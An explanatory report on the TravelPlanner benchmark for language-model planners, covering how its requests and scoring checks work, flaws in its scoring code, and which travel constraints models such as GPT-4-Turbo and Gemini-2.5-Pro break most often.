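# How language-model planners break constraints on TravelPlanner and similar benchmarks

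## What TravelPlanner asks for and how it scores a plan

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers can connect it to other software, such as a flight search. The model writes a command with two cities and a date, the software runs the search, and the model reads the result before writing its next step. Researchers call this tool use. A language-model planner is a large language model asked to produce a plan, with or without tools.

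Planning is hard for these models because the parts of a plan depend on one another. A hotel may suit a family perfectly and still leave too little money for the flight home. The hotel's listing alone isn't enough to spot this problem, so someone who books the hotel before checking the price of the flight will discover it only after booking.

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark made up of 1,225 travel requests, a closed database of flights, roads, restaurants, attractions and lodgings, and a program that marks each itinerary. OpenAI's GPT-4 met every constraint in 0.6% of cases when it had to look up the travel information itself. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that even strong general models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 score below 15%, and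 *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) uses the same scoring protocol.

### One request from start to finish

Xie and colleagues print an example request from TravelPlanner's training set, along with a plan that a person made for it. A party of five wants to travel from Indianapolis to Colorado for a week, from March 11 to March 17, 2022, and visit three cities on a budget of $15,100. They are bringing their pets, want each lodging to themselves, and hope to eat Mexican, Italian, Mediterranean and Indian food.

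A language-model planner has to look up almost everything the trip requires, including which three cities to visit. It has six search tools. CitySearch lists the cities in a state, and FlightSearch lists the flights between two cities on a given date. DistanceMatrix gives the distance, time and cost of a drive, by own car or by taxi. RestaurantSearch, AttractionSearch and AccommodationSearch list the restaurants, attractions and accommodation in a city. Together, the tools search nearly four million records, all but about 38,000 of which are flights. The model uses NotebookWrite to copy search results into a notebook, then Planner to pass the request and the notebook on for the writing of the itinerary. Any flight that the model found but didn't save is lost at that point. The run fails if the model needs more than 30 steps, and it stops early if the model makes three failed attempts in a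 row or keeps repeating an action.

This is two-stage mode: gather first, then plan. It is the setting of the 0.6% result.

In the human solution to the Colorado request, the party drives to Grand Junction, then Alamosa, then Denver, spends two nights in each city, and drives home. The plan names 17 different restaurants and one lodging per city. The driving costs $230 in total, which leaves nearly the whole budget for rooms and meals. The plan is laid out as a table with one row per day and eight fields per row: day, current city, transportation, breakfast, attractions, lunch, dinner and accommodation. A dash marks an empty field.

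Models tend to write their itineraries as ordinary text, so a second model converts each one into this grid before scoring. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo for the conversion, and Wu and colleagues also use a formatting model. The scoring program then looks up each name in the database and calculates the price of the trip, ignoring any total the planner gave. It treats attractions as free and multiplies air fares and average meal prices by the number of travellers. It counts one car for every five people and one taxi for every four, rounding up, so the Colorado party needs one car but would need two taxis. For lodgings, it divides the party size by the maximum occupancy, again rounding up, and charges for that many units each night.

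Xie and colleagues also built an easier setting, sole-planning mode, in which the planner receives the destination cities and their listings at the outset and only has to write the itinerary. GPT-4-Turbo's final pass rate on the test set was 4.4% in this mode. Being given the cities helps more than it seems to, because they come from the human plan, which passed every check, so they certainly allow a solution. In two-stage mode, the planner may choose three cities that allow no solution within the budget, and then it can't succeed however well it fills in the itinerary.

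### How the requests and budgets came about

The 1,225 requests are split into 45 for training, 180 for validation (trial runs during development) and 1,000 for testing. *Can We Rely on LLM Agents to Draft Long-Horizon Plans?* (2024) describes each training example as a request paired with its reference information and a human-made plan. Trips last 3, 5 or 7 days. A three-day trip goes to one city named in the request. For longer trips, the planner has to choose two or three cities within a state.

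Requests also come in three levels of difficulty. An easy request is for a single traveller and sets a budget. A medium request is for two to eight people and adds one requirement about cuisine, room type or room rules. A hard request adds three requirements, which can also concern transportation. The Colorado request is hard because it asks for four cuisines and for entire lodgings that allow pets, in addition to setting a $15,100 budget. The three durations and three levels of difficulty make nine groups. The training and validation sets each have the same number of requests in every group, while the groups in the test set range from 82 to 122 requests.

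TravelPlanner's requests are synthetic. Xie and colleagues drew the departure city, destination and dates at random, added requirements from a fixed pool, and had GPT-4 turn the result into a natural-sounding message. *ChinaTravel*, a later benchmark, objects that requests built this way leave out the open-ended way in which people state what they want. This omission matters less when testing only whether a planner can satisfy clearly stated constraints.

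The database is partly synthetic too. The flights come from real records from March 2022, but their prices are the distance multiplied by a random factor between 0.2 and 0.5. Xie and colleagues took restaurants from one public dataset and Airbnb lodgings from another, then assigned both to American cities at random, which is why the Colorado group stays at the "Lovely 1 BD on the Upper West Side" in Grand Junction. Because of this random assignment, a planner has to work from the listings and cannot pass by remembering real places.

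Each request started with a budget set by rough rules. Twenty graduate students then wrote one plan per request, earning an average of $0.80 a plan for about 12 minutes' work. A plan entered the dataset only if it met every constraint in the scoring program. Xie and colleagues then reset each budget using the cost of the human plan, because the first budgets might have been generous enough to let too many plans pass.

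So the planner has to match a person's spending on the same trip. If it picks pleasant-looking restaurants and mid-priced rooms without tracking the total, it may go over budget. Xie and colleagues do not state how much slack they left, so it is hard to tell how tight a given budget is. The students had no instruction to find the cheapest possible trip, so cheaper plans may well exist for many requests.

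The same procedure guarantees that every request has at least one solution, so a planner that replies that the budget is too small is always wrong. *TREK* (2026), which compares travel benchmarks, points out that TravelPlanner therefore never tests whether a planner can recognise an impossible request.

The human plans entered the data only after passing the program, and Xie and colleagues corrected errors they found along the way. The plans therefore don't show that people score 100%, though they are sometimes read that way. It is an open question how often a person would pass on the first attempt without seeing the rules.

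### The thirteen checks

The scoring program runs eight commonsense checks, which cover rules the request does not mention, and up to five hard-constraint checks, which cover the traveller's stated requirements. The failures in the last column below are made-up variations on the Colorado trip.

| Kind | Constraint | What the plan has to do | A plan that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Within sandbox | Use only flights, places and lodgings in the database | Gives a flight number that no record has |
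| Commonsense | Complete information | Leave out nothing essential | Has no lodging for the fourth night |
| Commonsense | Within current city | Keep each day's activities in that day's city or cities | Puts dinner in Denver on a day spent in Alamosa |
| Commonsense | Reasonable city route | Move between cities in a sensible order and return home | Ends in Denver |
| Commonsense | Diverse restaurants | Use no restaurant twice | Returns to Kings Kulfi for breakfast |
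| Commonsense | Diverse attractions | Use no attraction twice | Visits Denver Zoo on two days |
| Commonsense | Non-conflicting transportation | Combine only means of travel that fit together | Drives out and flies home |
| Commonsense | Minimum nights' stay | Stay as long as each lodging requires | Spends two nights where the minimum is three |
| Hard | Budget | Cost no more than the stated sum | Costs $15,400 |
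| Hard | Room rule | Choose lodgings whose rules suit the party | Books a place with a "No pets" rule |
| Hard | Room type | Match the type requested | Books a private room in a shared home |
| Hard | Cuisine | Include every cuisine requested | Has no Mediterranean meal all week |
| Hard | Transportation | Respect "no flight" or "no self-driving" | Flies, where the request rules flights out |

A hard constraint counts towards a plan's score only if the request contains it. The Colorado trip therefore has twelve checks, and an easy request has nine. Each requested cuisine must appear in at least one meal outside the departure city.

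The third category is environment constraints, such as the lack of a flight between two cities. Xie and colleagues do not score these separately. When there is no flight, a planner usually invents one or leaves a gap in the plan, and the first two checks in the table catch these errors.

The commonsense rule on transportation assumes that travelers drive their own cars. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024) states it as no self-driving if the trip also involves a flight or a taxi. This is sensible for a traveler's own car, which would be left at the airport, but it makes no sense for a rental car. A plan to fly somewhere and rent a car therefore breaks the rule even though it is reasonable.

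The minimum nights' stay rule is an odder case because it depends on a number in the accommodation listing. General knowledge would not tell a traveller that one apartment requires three nights and the next only two, so a planner that breaks this rule has failed to use a figure in its data. The rule is much more like the budget, and Xie and colleagues group the two as global constraints, which depend on many choices at once. But the scoring program counts it with the commonsense rules, so a low commonsense score may mostly reflect failures to use the supplied data.

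### From single checks to a pass rate

The simplest score is the delivery rate, the share of requests for which the planner hands in any complete plan at all. The others depend on the checks. Write P for the set of plans, C(p) for the constraints of one kind that apply to plan p, and let "passed" equal 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then, with sums over all plans p, and over each constraint c in C(p) where c appears:

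micro pass rate = Σ Σ passed(c, p) / Σ |C(p)|

macro pass rate = Σ passed(C(p), p) / |P|

The micro pass rate pools all the individual checks and gives the share that succeeded. The macro pass rate gives the share of plans that passed every check of the kind in question, commonsense or hard. The final pass rate has the same form as the macro rate, but C(p) now takes in both kinds together:

final pass rate = Σ passed(all constraints on p, p) / |P|

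Suppose a planner submits two plans, one that passes every commonsense check and one that fails a single check because it repeats a restaurant. The planner's micro rate is 93.8%, because it passed 15 of 16 checks, but its macro rate is 50%, because only one of the two plans passed them all.

A request with no plan counts as failing every check, so a model can have a low micro rate simply because it delivered few plans. Mistral-7B, a small open model, delivered plans for only 7.0% of the test requests in two-stage mode and had a commonsense micro rate of 4.8%. It passed about 69% of the commonsense checks on the plans it did deliver.

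The gap between micro and macro rates can be large. On the test set, in sole-planning mode with a plain prompt, GPT-4-Turbo passed 80.6% of its commonsense checks, but only 15.2% of its plans passed all eight. Xie and colleagues think such gaps suggest that models attend to some constraints while overlooking others, and cannot consider them all together.

If a plan had an independent 80.6% chance of passing each of the eight checks, it would pass all eight 17.8% of the time (0.806 to the eighth power). The observed rate was 15.2%. Most of the drop from 80.6% would therefore occur even if the planner had no special trouble satisfying several constraints at once.

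The calculation treats all eight rules as equally difficult, but GPT-4-Turbo never repeated an attraction and broke the minimum-nights rule in about two plans out of three. Uneven pass rates make a plan less likely to pass all eight rules than even rates with the same average. Multiplying the eight separate rates at each level of difficulty and weighting the results by the number of requests gives a predicted macro rate of about 11.9% if failures are independent. The actual rate is higher, at 15.2%, so failures tend to some degree to occur in the same plans, perhaps because a long trip offers more chances to go wrong. If keeping one commonsense rule generally made the model break another, the actual rate should have been lower than predicted.

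The calculations above show that a large gap between micro and macro rates is weak evidence for a failure of joint reasoning, because a gap of about that size follows from how the two rates are defined. They don't show that GPT-4-Turbo was good at handling constraints jointly, since they leave out the budget, which is a hard constraint.

For comparison, Xie and colleagues ran a simple program called greedy search, which uses no language model. It visits the first cities on the list, takes the cheapest transport, the restaurant with the lowest average price and the cheapest lodging, and picks attractions at random. On the test set it passed 72.0% of the commonsense checks, not far behind GPT-4-Turbo. If the checks were independent, about 72 of the 1,000 plans (7.2%) would have passed all of them, but none did.

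The macro rate of zero is almost certainly due to how the program makes its choices. It always picks the cheapest restaurant in town, so it returns there for every meal and breaks the diversity rule on every trip. It also doesn't check minimum stays. Breaking one rule on every trip is enough to bring the macro rate to zero, however many other checks the plans pass.

Minimizing cost also helps greedy search meet the hard constraints, which are the travellers' own requirements. It passed all of them in 31.8% of the test plans, compared with 23.1% for sole-planning GPT-4-Turbo, the best model at the time. However, none of the greedy search plans was acceptable overall.

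### What the planner knows about the rules

The request contains the hard constraints, but in the plain version of sole-planning mode, the prompt does not list the eight commonsense rules. It instructs the model to take everything from the supplied data, follow the format of an example, and make all details agree with common sense.

The *TravelPlanner Leaderboard*, where researchers submit plans for official scoring, prohibits hand-written evaluation cues in prompts, including "direct hints of common sense", and results that rely on them may be disqualified. It also prohibits converting the test requests from natural language into a structured form for optimisation. On the training set, developers may use feedback from the scoring program however they like, for example to train a model.

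When Xie and colleagues tested ReAct and Reflexion, two prompting methods in which the model alternates between reasoning and action, they told the model that meals and attractions should be diverse. This revealed two of the eight rules that their prompts otherwise leave out, so the scores for these methods and for the plain prompt are not based on quite the same information.

*Smart Language Agents in Real-World Planning* (2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo improved significantly when the prompt spelled out the constraints it had met poorly. The leaderboard would reject such a prompt, but the result implies that some of the failures came from the model not knowing what the scoring program would count.

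The ban makes sense if the aim is to test whether a model uses ordinary judgement, since a human travel agent needs no reminder to book a room for every night. But it also means that the final pass rate combines two abilities, guessing the unwritten rules and building a plan that obeys them, and doesn't measure each one separately. Scores from planners that have seen the rules, either in a prompt or through a program that reports violations, should be reported apart from scores under the leaderboard's conditions.

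The rules are debatable. Xie and colleagues write that the criteria reflect their own consensus, that definitions of common sense differ, and that they welcome discussion. A plan that uses the same restaurant twice fails the benchmark, but it may still make a good holiday, since many travellers would happily return to a good restaurant.

A plan can also pass every check and still be bad. The human plan for Colorado passed them all and serves as the reference, yet on day one the party drives 2,132 kilometres, which the plan lists as taking 19 hours and 21 minutes, and then has dinner in Grand Junction. On day seven they drive for more than 15 hours after breakfast in Denver. The checks cover cities and days but take little account of time within a day. Xie and colleagues include among their examples of failure an itinerary with an 8:20 a.m. flight out of Houston, followed by a museum visit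 and lunch in Houston the same day. They rightly call it illogical, but the rule about the current city, as they state it, would allow the museum and the lunch because Houston is one of that day's cities.

A plan that passes uses places and flights that are in the database, fits the budget as the program calculates it, and breaks none of the other listed rules. Passing does not depend on whether the attractions are worth seeing or on how many searches the planner needed. *TREK* lists the number of searches among the things TravelPlanner does not measure.

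### Hidden conditions and errors in the scoring

In the published code, the hard-constraint checks on budget, room rule and room type skip any place that is not in the database. An invented hotel therefore adds nothing to the plan's total cost, and it cannot fail the checks for room type or for rules such as a ban on pets. If the program ran these checks on every plan, a planner could stay within any budget by inventing every place in the plan.

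The published scores on the hard constraints are very difficult to explain if the checks ignore invented places, unless something else fails those plans first. In two-stage mode, GPT-3.5-Turbo delivered 91.8% of the test plans and passed 57.9% of all commonsense checks, but only 0.5% of the hard ones. Wu and colleagues found that small Qwen2.5 models, before any training on the task, passed between 30% and 56% of the commonsense checks and at most 0.7% of the hard ones.

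The likely explanation is that the program scores hard constraints only when a plan is complete and uses real entries, and otherwise counts them all as failed. GPT-4-Turbo's results fit this, since its pass rate on each hard constraint is lower than its pass rate on the within-sandbox check in both modes and at every level of difficulty. The program cannot also require a plan to pass all eight commonsense checks, because no greedy search plan did, yet 31.8% of them passed every hard constraint. This is an inference from the scores, but they would be hard to explain otherwise.

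If it is right, a planner could score low on hard constraints without having ignored the traveller's wishes, because one wrong flight number would make a plan lose credit for budget, pets and cuisine together. In two-stage mode, only about a third of GPT-4-Turbo's plans passed the within-sandbox check, so no hard-constraint rate there could rise above about a third. The effect is milder in sole-planning mode, where 79.3% of its plans passed the check. GPT-4-Turbo kept to the budget on 25.1% of hard requests in that mode, so the rate among plans that could earn a budget pass was about 32% or a little more.

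The code and the paper also contain some mistakes. One published version of the transportation check looks for "Self-driving" with a capital S, but the leaderboard's instructions give the entry in lower case. A plan in the recommended format could therefore include driving for the whole trip when the request rules it out, and the check would not flag it. The reference plans capitalize the word, so the check does catch this error in plans that copy their style. The price lookup uses the first record in the right city whose name contains the name in the plan, so a shortened restaurant name can return another restaurant's price.

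Xie and colleagues also misstate driving costs, giving the price of self-driving as the distance times 1 and that of a taxi as the distance times 0.15. In the records, driving 1,348 kilometres in one's own car costs $67 and the same journey by taxi costs $1,348, so the factors are about 0.05 and 1. The Colorado plan matches the records. Anyone who rebuilt the database from the paper's text would price self-driving about twenty times too high, and many of the budgets would then be too small.

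The strangest error is in the worked example that the prompt gives planners in sole-planning mode, which pairs a request with a plan for a different trip. The request is for seven people to travel from Roanoke to Illinois for a week without flying. The plan covers three days, starts in Ithaca, and includes flights to Charlotte and back. It also sends the travellers to the Olive Tree Cafe on both the second and third days, which breaks the rule on diverse restaurants. The example is meant to demonstrate the format, and a capable model may take nothing else from it. Still, every planner sees a plan that disregards the request right beside the instruction to use common sense, and Xie and colleagues report no run with a corrected example to show how much this hurt performance.

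The scoring program has also changed. The file history of osunlp's *TravelPlannerLeaderboard*, the repository behind the leaderboard, shows changes to the hard-constraint checks and the main evaluation file roughly three months after the first upload. Two scores from different dates may therefore be based on slightly different rules, even if both papers cite the same benchmark.

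## Which constraints models break most often

In the first results, from early 2024, most plans broke more than one constraint, so it is hard to single out any one. Xie and colleagues ran five models in two-stage mode on the 1,000 test requests. GPT-4-Turbo produced six plans that passed every check (0.6%), and GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mixtral and Mistral-7B produced none. In sole-planning mode, where all the information is supplied, GPT-4-Turbo got 44 plans right (4.4%) and Gemini Pro 21 (2.1%), while GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mixtral never got above 0.7%. Even in this easier mode, about two-thirds of GPT-4-Turbo's plans failed on both the commonsense rules and the traveller's requirements.

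Those totals are now out of date, but the breakdown by constraint is still useful because it covers one model in both modes. The cells below give GPT-4-Turbo's pass rates (%) on the test set for easy, medium and hard requests, in that order. A dash means that requests at that level never contain the constraint.

| Constraint | Sole-planning mode | Two-stage mode |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum nights' stay | 37.4 / 28.8 / 30.1 | 46.8 / 46.2 / 51.1 |
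| Budget | 37.4 / 35.1 / 25.1 | 10.1 / 8.4 / 4.4 |
| Room rule | – / 31.5 / 43.6 | – / 5.6 / 11.3 |
| Room type | – / 45.7 / 56.7 | – / 12.4 / 13.8 |
| Cuisine | – / 57.5 / 46.7 | – / 10.8 / 11.4 |
| Non-conflicting transportation | 60.1 / 56.5 / 87.5 | 70.1 / 73.3 / 83.1 |
| Within sandbox | 76.4 / 71.5 / 79.3 | 37.4 / 31.2 / 33.9 |
| Transportation | – / – / 77.5 | – / – / 18.6 |
| Within current city | 89.1 / 80.8 / 82.4 | 69.3 / 67.3 / 68.3 |
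| Diverse restaurants | 91.1 / 89.8 / 87.8 | 85.1 / 81.4 / 86.8 |
| Complete information | 94.5 / 96.4 / 96.2 | 53.4 / 52.9 / 58.0 |
| Reasonable city route | 99.4 / 99.7 / 99.1 | 44.5 / 45.6 / 54.9 |
| Diverse attractions | 100 / 100 / 100 | 94.3 / 90.4 / 94.0 |
| All constraints (final pass rate) | 8.0 / 2.7 / 2.2 | 1.1 / 0.3 / 0.3 |

The traveller's own requirements look like the main problem in the two-stage column, but many of these failures may result from invented entries. The model met the budget in 4 to 10% of cases and each of the other hard constraints in less than 20%. It kept to the database in only 31 to 37% of cases, and a plan with an invented entry probably also fails hard constraints such as those on budget and pets.

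When given the information, GPT-4-Turbo almost always found a sensible route, seldom left anything out and never repeated an attraction. Its lowest pass rates were on the minimum nights' stay (29 to 37%) and the budget (25 to 37%), and it did only slightly better on room rules. So even within one paper, the constraint that this model broke most depended on whether it was given the information.

### Missing and invented information

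The most common failures in two-stage mode start before the model begins to plan. Xie and colleagues compared the number of search results that GPT-4-Turbo saved to its notebook with the number that the reference plans needed. The model saved slightly too few results for places. On seven-day trips to three cities, it saved an average of 2.4 restaurant lists, 2.4 attraction lists and 2.5 accommodation lists, while the reference plans needed three of each.

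GPT-4-Turbo did far worse on transport. A seven-day trip has four legs, and the reference includes a flight search and a driving search for each. The model saved, on average, 0.8 flight searches and 1.2 driving searches. A planner doesn't strictly need both for the same leg, so the fairest comparison is between total saved entries and legs: 2.0 entries for four legs on seven-day trips, 1.8 for three on five-day trips, and 1.0 for two on three-day trips. Even if every entry covered a different leg, the model often had to plan a leg without any saved transport information.

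Only about half the two-stage plans had a reasonable route, compared with 99% when the model was given the listings. The model could evidently build a reasonable route, but in the two-stage runs it lacked the flights and drives to do so.

The missing leg can be the trip home. *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which separate copies of a model search, list the constraints, write the plan and check it. In one worked example, a traveller wants three days in Baltimore, starting from Pittsburgh. The first round of searching saves the drive to Baltimore but not the drive back. The planner includes a drive home anyway, and the checking model rejects the plan because that drive isn't in the saved information.

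Outright misuse of the tools was a smaller problem, at least for GPT-4-Turbo. Xie and colleagues attribute 37.3% of its tool-use errors to invalid actions and 6.0% to loops of repeated actions. GPT-4-Turbo failed to deliver a plan for 6.9% of the test requests, so if each of these errors ended a run, invalid actions would account for about 26 requests in 1,000 and loops for about four. The other models also passed wrong arguments to the tools, which GPT-4-Turbo did not do.

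Gemini Pro delivered plans for only 39.1% of the test requests in two-stage mode. Xie and colleagues note that it tended to refuse when it had not collected enough information. A traveller would surely prefer a refusal to a plan full of invented flights, but the refusal scores the same or slightly worse, because the invented plan can still pass the check on repeated restaurants.

### Budget and minimum stay

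The table's results for both global constraints are hard to interpret, especially those for the budget. The raw figures exaggerate how often GPT-4-Turbo overspent if plans with invented entries automatically fail the budget check. Choi and colleagues offer some support for the idea that they do, since their list of failure types includes "Eval unqualified", for plans whose hard constraints are not worth checking because details are missing or invented.

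In sole-planning mode, the share of plans that met the budget can be recalculated for usable plans only, meaning those that were complete and kept to the database. For easy requests, 94.5% of plans were complete and 76.4% kept to the database, so between 70.9% and 76.4% did both. Since 37.4% of all plans for easy requests met the budget, the rate among usable plans was between 49% and 53%. The corrected rate was 49% to 52% for medium requests and about 32% for hard requests, up from 25% for hard requests before the correction. So about half of the usable plans for easy and medium requests went over budget, as did about two-thirds of those for hard requests. These overspending rates are somewhat lower than those in the table.

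In two-stage mode, the correction is almost useless because too many plans were excluded before the budget check. It shows only that at least 27% of the usable plans for easy requests and at least 13% of those for hard requests met the budget. The true rates could be much higher.

GPT-4-Turbo passed the minimum-stay check in 46 to 51% of cases in the two-stage setting, where it had to find its own information, but in only 29 to 37% when it was given everything it needed. This is probably because an invented hotel has no minimum stay on record for the plan to violate. Pass rates for the conflicting-transportation check are also 10 to 17 points higher in the two-stage setting on easy and medium requests, perhaps because a plan that is missing a flight has nothing for a drive to conflict with. One error can therefore prevent a second from being detected, as well as cause a plan to fail two checks.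 A planner's minimum-stay score may fall when it stops inventing hotels.

In another run by Xie and colleagues, a change of prompting method shifted GPT-4-Turbo's failures mainly to the commonsense rules. The model used the Reflexion method in sole-planning mode, where it can ask for the cost of each day's plan and gets written comments on its earlier mistakes. On the 180 validation requests, 40.0% of the plans met every hard constraint, up from 22.2% with the plain prompt. The share that met every commonsense rule fell from 17.2% to 6.1%, partly because the model delivered plans for only 80.6% of requests. The final pass rate fell from 4.4% to 3.3%, or from eight plans to six.

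### Rooms, meals and transport

For other requirements, the planner only has to check an attribute in an entry's listing, such as a rule against pets. These requirements don't depend on a running total, so one would expect them to be easier.

Some of them were. GPT-4-Turbo respected a ban on flying or driving in 77.5% of hard requests in sole-planning mode, while 79.3% of its plans for hard requests kept to the database. Nearly every plan that could earn the mark did earn it. (The program may have missed some forbidden drives because of how it handles capital letters, so the true rate could be a little lower.)

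On medium requests, the model passed the room-rule check 31.5% of the time, less often than it met the budget. After correcting for unusable plans, the rate was roughly 45%, compared with about 65% for room type and 82% for cuisine. On hard requests, the corrected rates were about 56% for room rules, 73% for room type and 60% for cuisine. These corrections are rougher than the ones for the budget because they assume that requests with a room rule led to unusable plans as often as other requests did.

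Choi and colleagues found a similar weakness on Flex-TravelPlanner, a variant in which the traveller adds a requirement after receiving the first plan. They used ReAct prompting with search tools, apparently with Gemini-2.5-Pro. When the late requirement was a room rule, the revised plan met all the hard constraints in 36.4% of 77 cases, compared with 46.9% for a room type, 47.9% for a cuisine and 51.7% for a budget. The comparison is not clean because the requests differ in what else they contain, but this is a second case in which the planner did worse with a simple line in a listing than with the total cost.

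On medium requests, GPT-4-Turbo had about as much difficulty with a rule about pets or smoking as with the budget, even though a planner can check such a rule by reading one listing. Xie and colleagues single out the two global constraints, budget and minimum stay, as the ones models struggle with. This is fair for the minimum stay but only partly right for the budget.

### Difficulty and trip length

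GPT-4-Turbo's final pass rate in sole-planning mode was 8.0% on easy requests (28 passing plans), 2.7% on medium (9) and 2.2% on hard (7). Xie and colleagues conclude that performance deteriorates as they add constraints. The drop from easy to medium is clear enough, but the difference between 9 and 7 is noise. In two-stage mode, 4, 1 and 1 plans passed, too few to support any conclusion about difficulty.

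Hard requests add three requirements where medium requests add one, so it is a little surprising that they weren't worse. Part of the reason may be that their plans mixed incompatible means of transport far less often, a mistake the model isn't told to avoid. In the table, they passed that check 87.5% of the time, against 56.5% for medium requests. Only hard requests can rule out flying or driving, and this extra requirement helps the model avoid the mistake because ruling out one makes it much harder to combine the two.

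The results of Choi and colleagues fit this explanation. They tested newer models on the validation set in two-stage mode, with up to 120 tool calls per request, and reported scores for 60 requests at each level of difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4 with ReAct had a final pass rate of 11.7% at all three levels. Gemini-2.5-Pro with ReAct fell from 35.0% on easy requests to 21.7% on hard ones. But the full ATLAS system with Gemini-2.5-Pro did best on hard requests, at 55.0%, compared with 43.3% on easy and 35.0% on medium ones. It did better on hard requests than on easy ones because it met all the commonsense rules more often, in 61.7% of cases compared with 45.0%.

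Trip length made a much bigger difference:

| Final pass rate, two-stage mode, validation set | 3 days | 5 days | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, ReAct | 45.0% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, ATLAS | 75.0% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ReAct | 28.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ATLAS | 46.7% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

In every row, most of the fall comes between three and five days, with little or none after that. If trip length alone caused the fall, seven-day plans should be noticeably worse than five-day plans. But the task also changes at five days, when the planner has to start choosing the cities itself and must find ones with affordable rooms and transport between them.

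Some of the apparent effect of difficulty in the 2024 figures is probably an effect of trip length, because three-day trips make up 35% of the easy test requests but only 26% of the hard ones.

### Newer models

By 2025, models were much better at finding information and meeting the stated requirements, and commonsense rules accounted for a larger share of the remaining failures. The commonsense rules they broke differed somewhat from those GPT-4-Turbo had broken.

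Choi and colleagues counted commonsense failures on the validation set before and after adding their checking and repeated searching. Minimum-stay violations fell from 33 to 4. If these counts are out of 180 plans, even the version without checking broke the rule in about 18% of cases, whereas GPT-4-Turbo broke it in about half of its two-stage cases. Invented details and missing information also became much rarer. Conflicting transportation and repeated restaurants remained prominent errors.

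GPT-4-Turbo had seldom repeated a restaurant. This rule moved up the list because other failures became less common, not because models got worse at following it. Both remaining rules are also among the debatable ones, which a sensible traveller might break. When Choi and colleagues told the system about these two rules, its final pass rate rose from 44.4% to 59.4% with Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 23.3% to 33.3% with Claude Sonnet 4. For Gemini, that is 27 more successful plans, where 100 had failed before. The remaining failures were mostly illogical routes, with some invented details.

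Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, a small Google model, shows a similar pattern. *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) tested it with several standard prompting methods, probably in sole-planning mode. With ReAct, 61.7% of its plans met every hard constraint, but only 7.2% passed overall. This means 54.5% of plans gave the traveller everything they had asked for but broke a commonsense rule. Only 8.9% followed every commonsense rule but broke a hard constraint. For GPT-4-Turbo in sole-planning mode, these shares were 18.7% and 10.8%.

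Under the scoring rules, a plan can pass the hard constraints only if it is complete and uses real entries. A plan that passes them but fails the commonsense constraints must therefore have failed at least one of the other six checks. Models also still went over budget. Jeong and colleagues report that this happened on 20 to 30% of feasible tasks when the model wrote the plan in a single pass.

SDP builds the plan one choice at a time, and a program filters the options before the model sees them. The system works from the benchmark's reference data, as in sole-planning mode, and its filters apply many of the scoring rules. Its final pass rate of 61.7% with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite is therefore not comparable with the rate for a plain prompt, though its failures are still informative. The published rates are consistent with a run on the 180 validation requests. If that is the set used, 69 plans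 failed the commonsense category, each on exactly one check.

This regularity suggests that a single rule causes most of the failures. Jeong and colleagues describe five filters: membership of the database, the traveller's requirements, consistent transport, no repeated places and price. The minimum stay is not among them, although they say that the options satisfy every check. It is therefore the most likely cause, but this is a guess from the totals. They do report that runs which got stuck did so mostly when choosing a hotel or transport home.

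The budget is again the constraint broken most often in *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026), which trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to plan with search tools. The paper attributes 34.0% of 200 failures to overspending and 23.5% to repeated venues. On five-day trips, a baseline that plans one day after another was within budget in 98% of cases on day one, 76% on day three and 42% on day five. If spending is counted cumulatively, this rate cannot rise from one day to the next, because a trip within budget on day five was also within it on every earlier day. The most useful figure is then the 42%, the share of whole trips that stayed within budget.

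Bui and colleagues' breakdown needs some caution. Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute 45% of failures to the budget. They also say that their method cut repeated venues from 8.7% to 1.5%, yet in their test-set table the baseline passes the check on diverse venues 99.4% of the time. Different samples might explain this, but the researchers don't say so. In the same table, the baseline keeps to the database in 85.9% of cases and finds a feasible route in 98.3%, though these constraints were among the worst failures for GPT-4-Turbo with tools.

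Which constraints break most often also depends on the environment. In August 2025, Choi and colleagues replaced the closed database with live Google searches and dropped the requirements on room type and room rules, which real search results rarely state. After each plan, they told the system which constraints it had broken. Repeated restaurants and conflicting transport, the two persistent errors in the closed database, disappeared easily under every method they tried, because the web offers almost endless alternatives. Invented details remained a problem. With ReAct, the share of plans without them was 76.2% at first and 76.1% after two rounds of feedback.

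## Why models break constraints that are in front of them

In sole-planning mode, the prompt contains each hotel's price and minimum stay, yet about two-thirds of GPT-4-Turbo's plans broke the minimum-stay rule. Missing information can't explain these failures. Researchers have proposed several other causes but have tested few of them directly, and much of the evidence is individual failed plans.

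### Early choices that are hard to undo

Suppose a traveller has $600 for a two-night trip, and meals and other costs come to $130. A return flight costs $300, and driving there and back costs $180. Hotel A charges $80 a night but has a three-night minimum stay. Hotel B charges $120 a night and has no minimum.

| Transport | Hotel | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | A | $590 | Breaks the minimum stay |
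| Flight | B | $670 | $70 over budget |
| Drive | A | $470 | Breaks the minimum stay |
| Drive | B | $550 | Meets both constraints |

The flight leaves $170 for the hotel, or $85 a night, and hotel A costs less than that. Only when the planner reads hotel A's minimum stay does it find that the hotel is ruled out. Hotel B would put the trip over budget, so the planner has to go back and give up the flight. This is called backtracking. A constraint solver does it automatically, but a language model has to recognize that an earlier choice caused the problem.

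TravelPlanner's format puts transportation before accommodation in every row, so a model that writes the plan from left to right names the flight before the hotel. In the TravelPlanner paper, Xie and colleagues attribute models' trouble with budgets and minimum stays to this left-to-right writing, and they call for methods that can backtrack or look ahead. This is their interpretation of the low pass rates, and they didn't test it, for example by having the model choose the hotel first.

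Dead ends like the one in the example occur on the benchmark. Choi and colleagues describe a case in which no lodging in the chosen cities both allows children under ten and offers a private room. To fix the plan, the planner has to change a city, along with the transport and meals planned around it.

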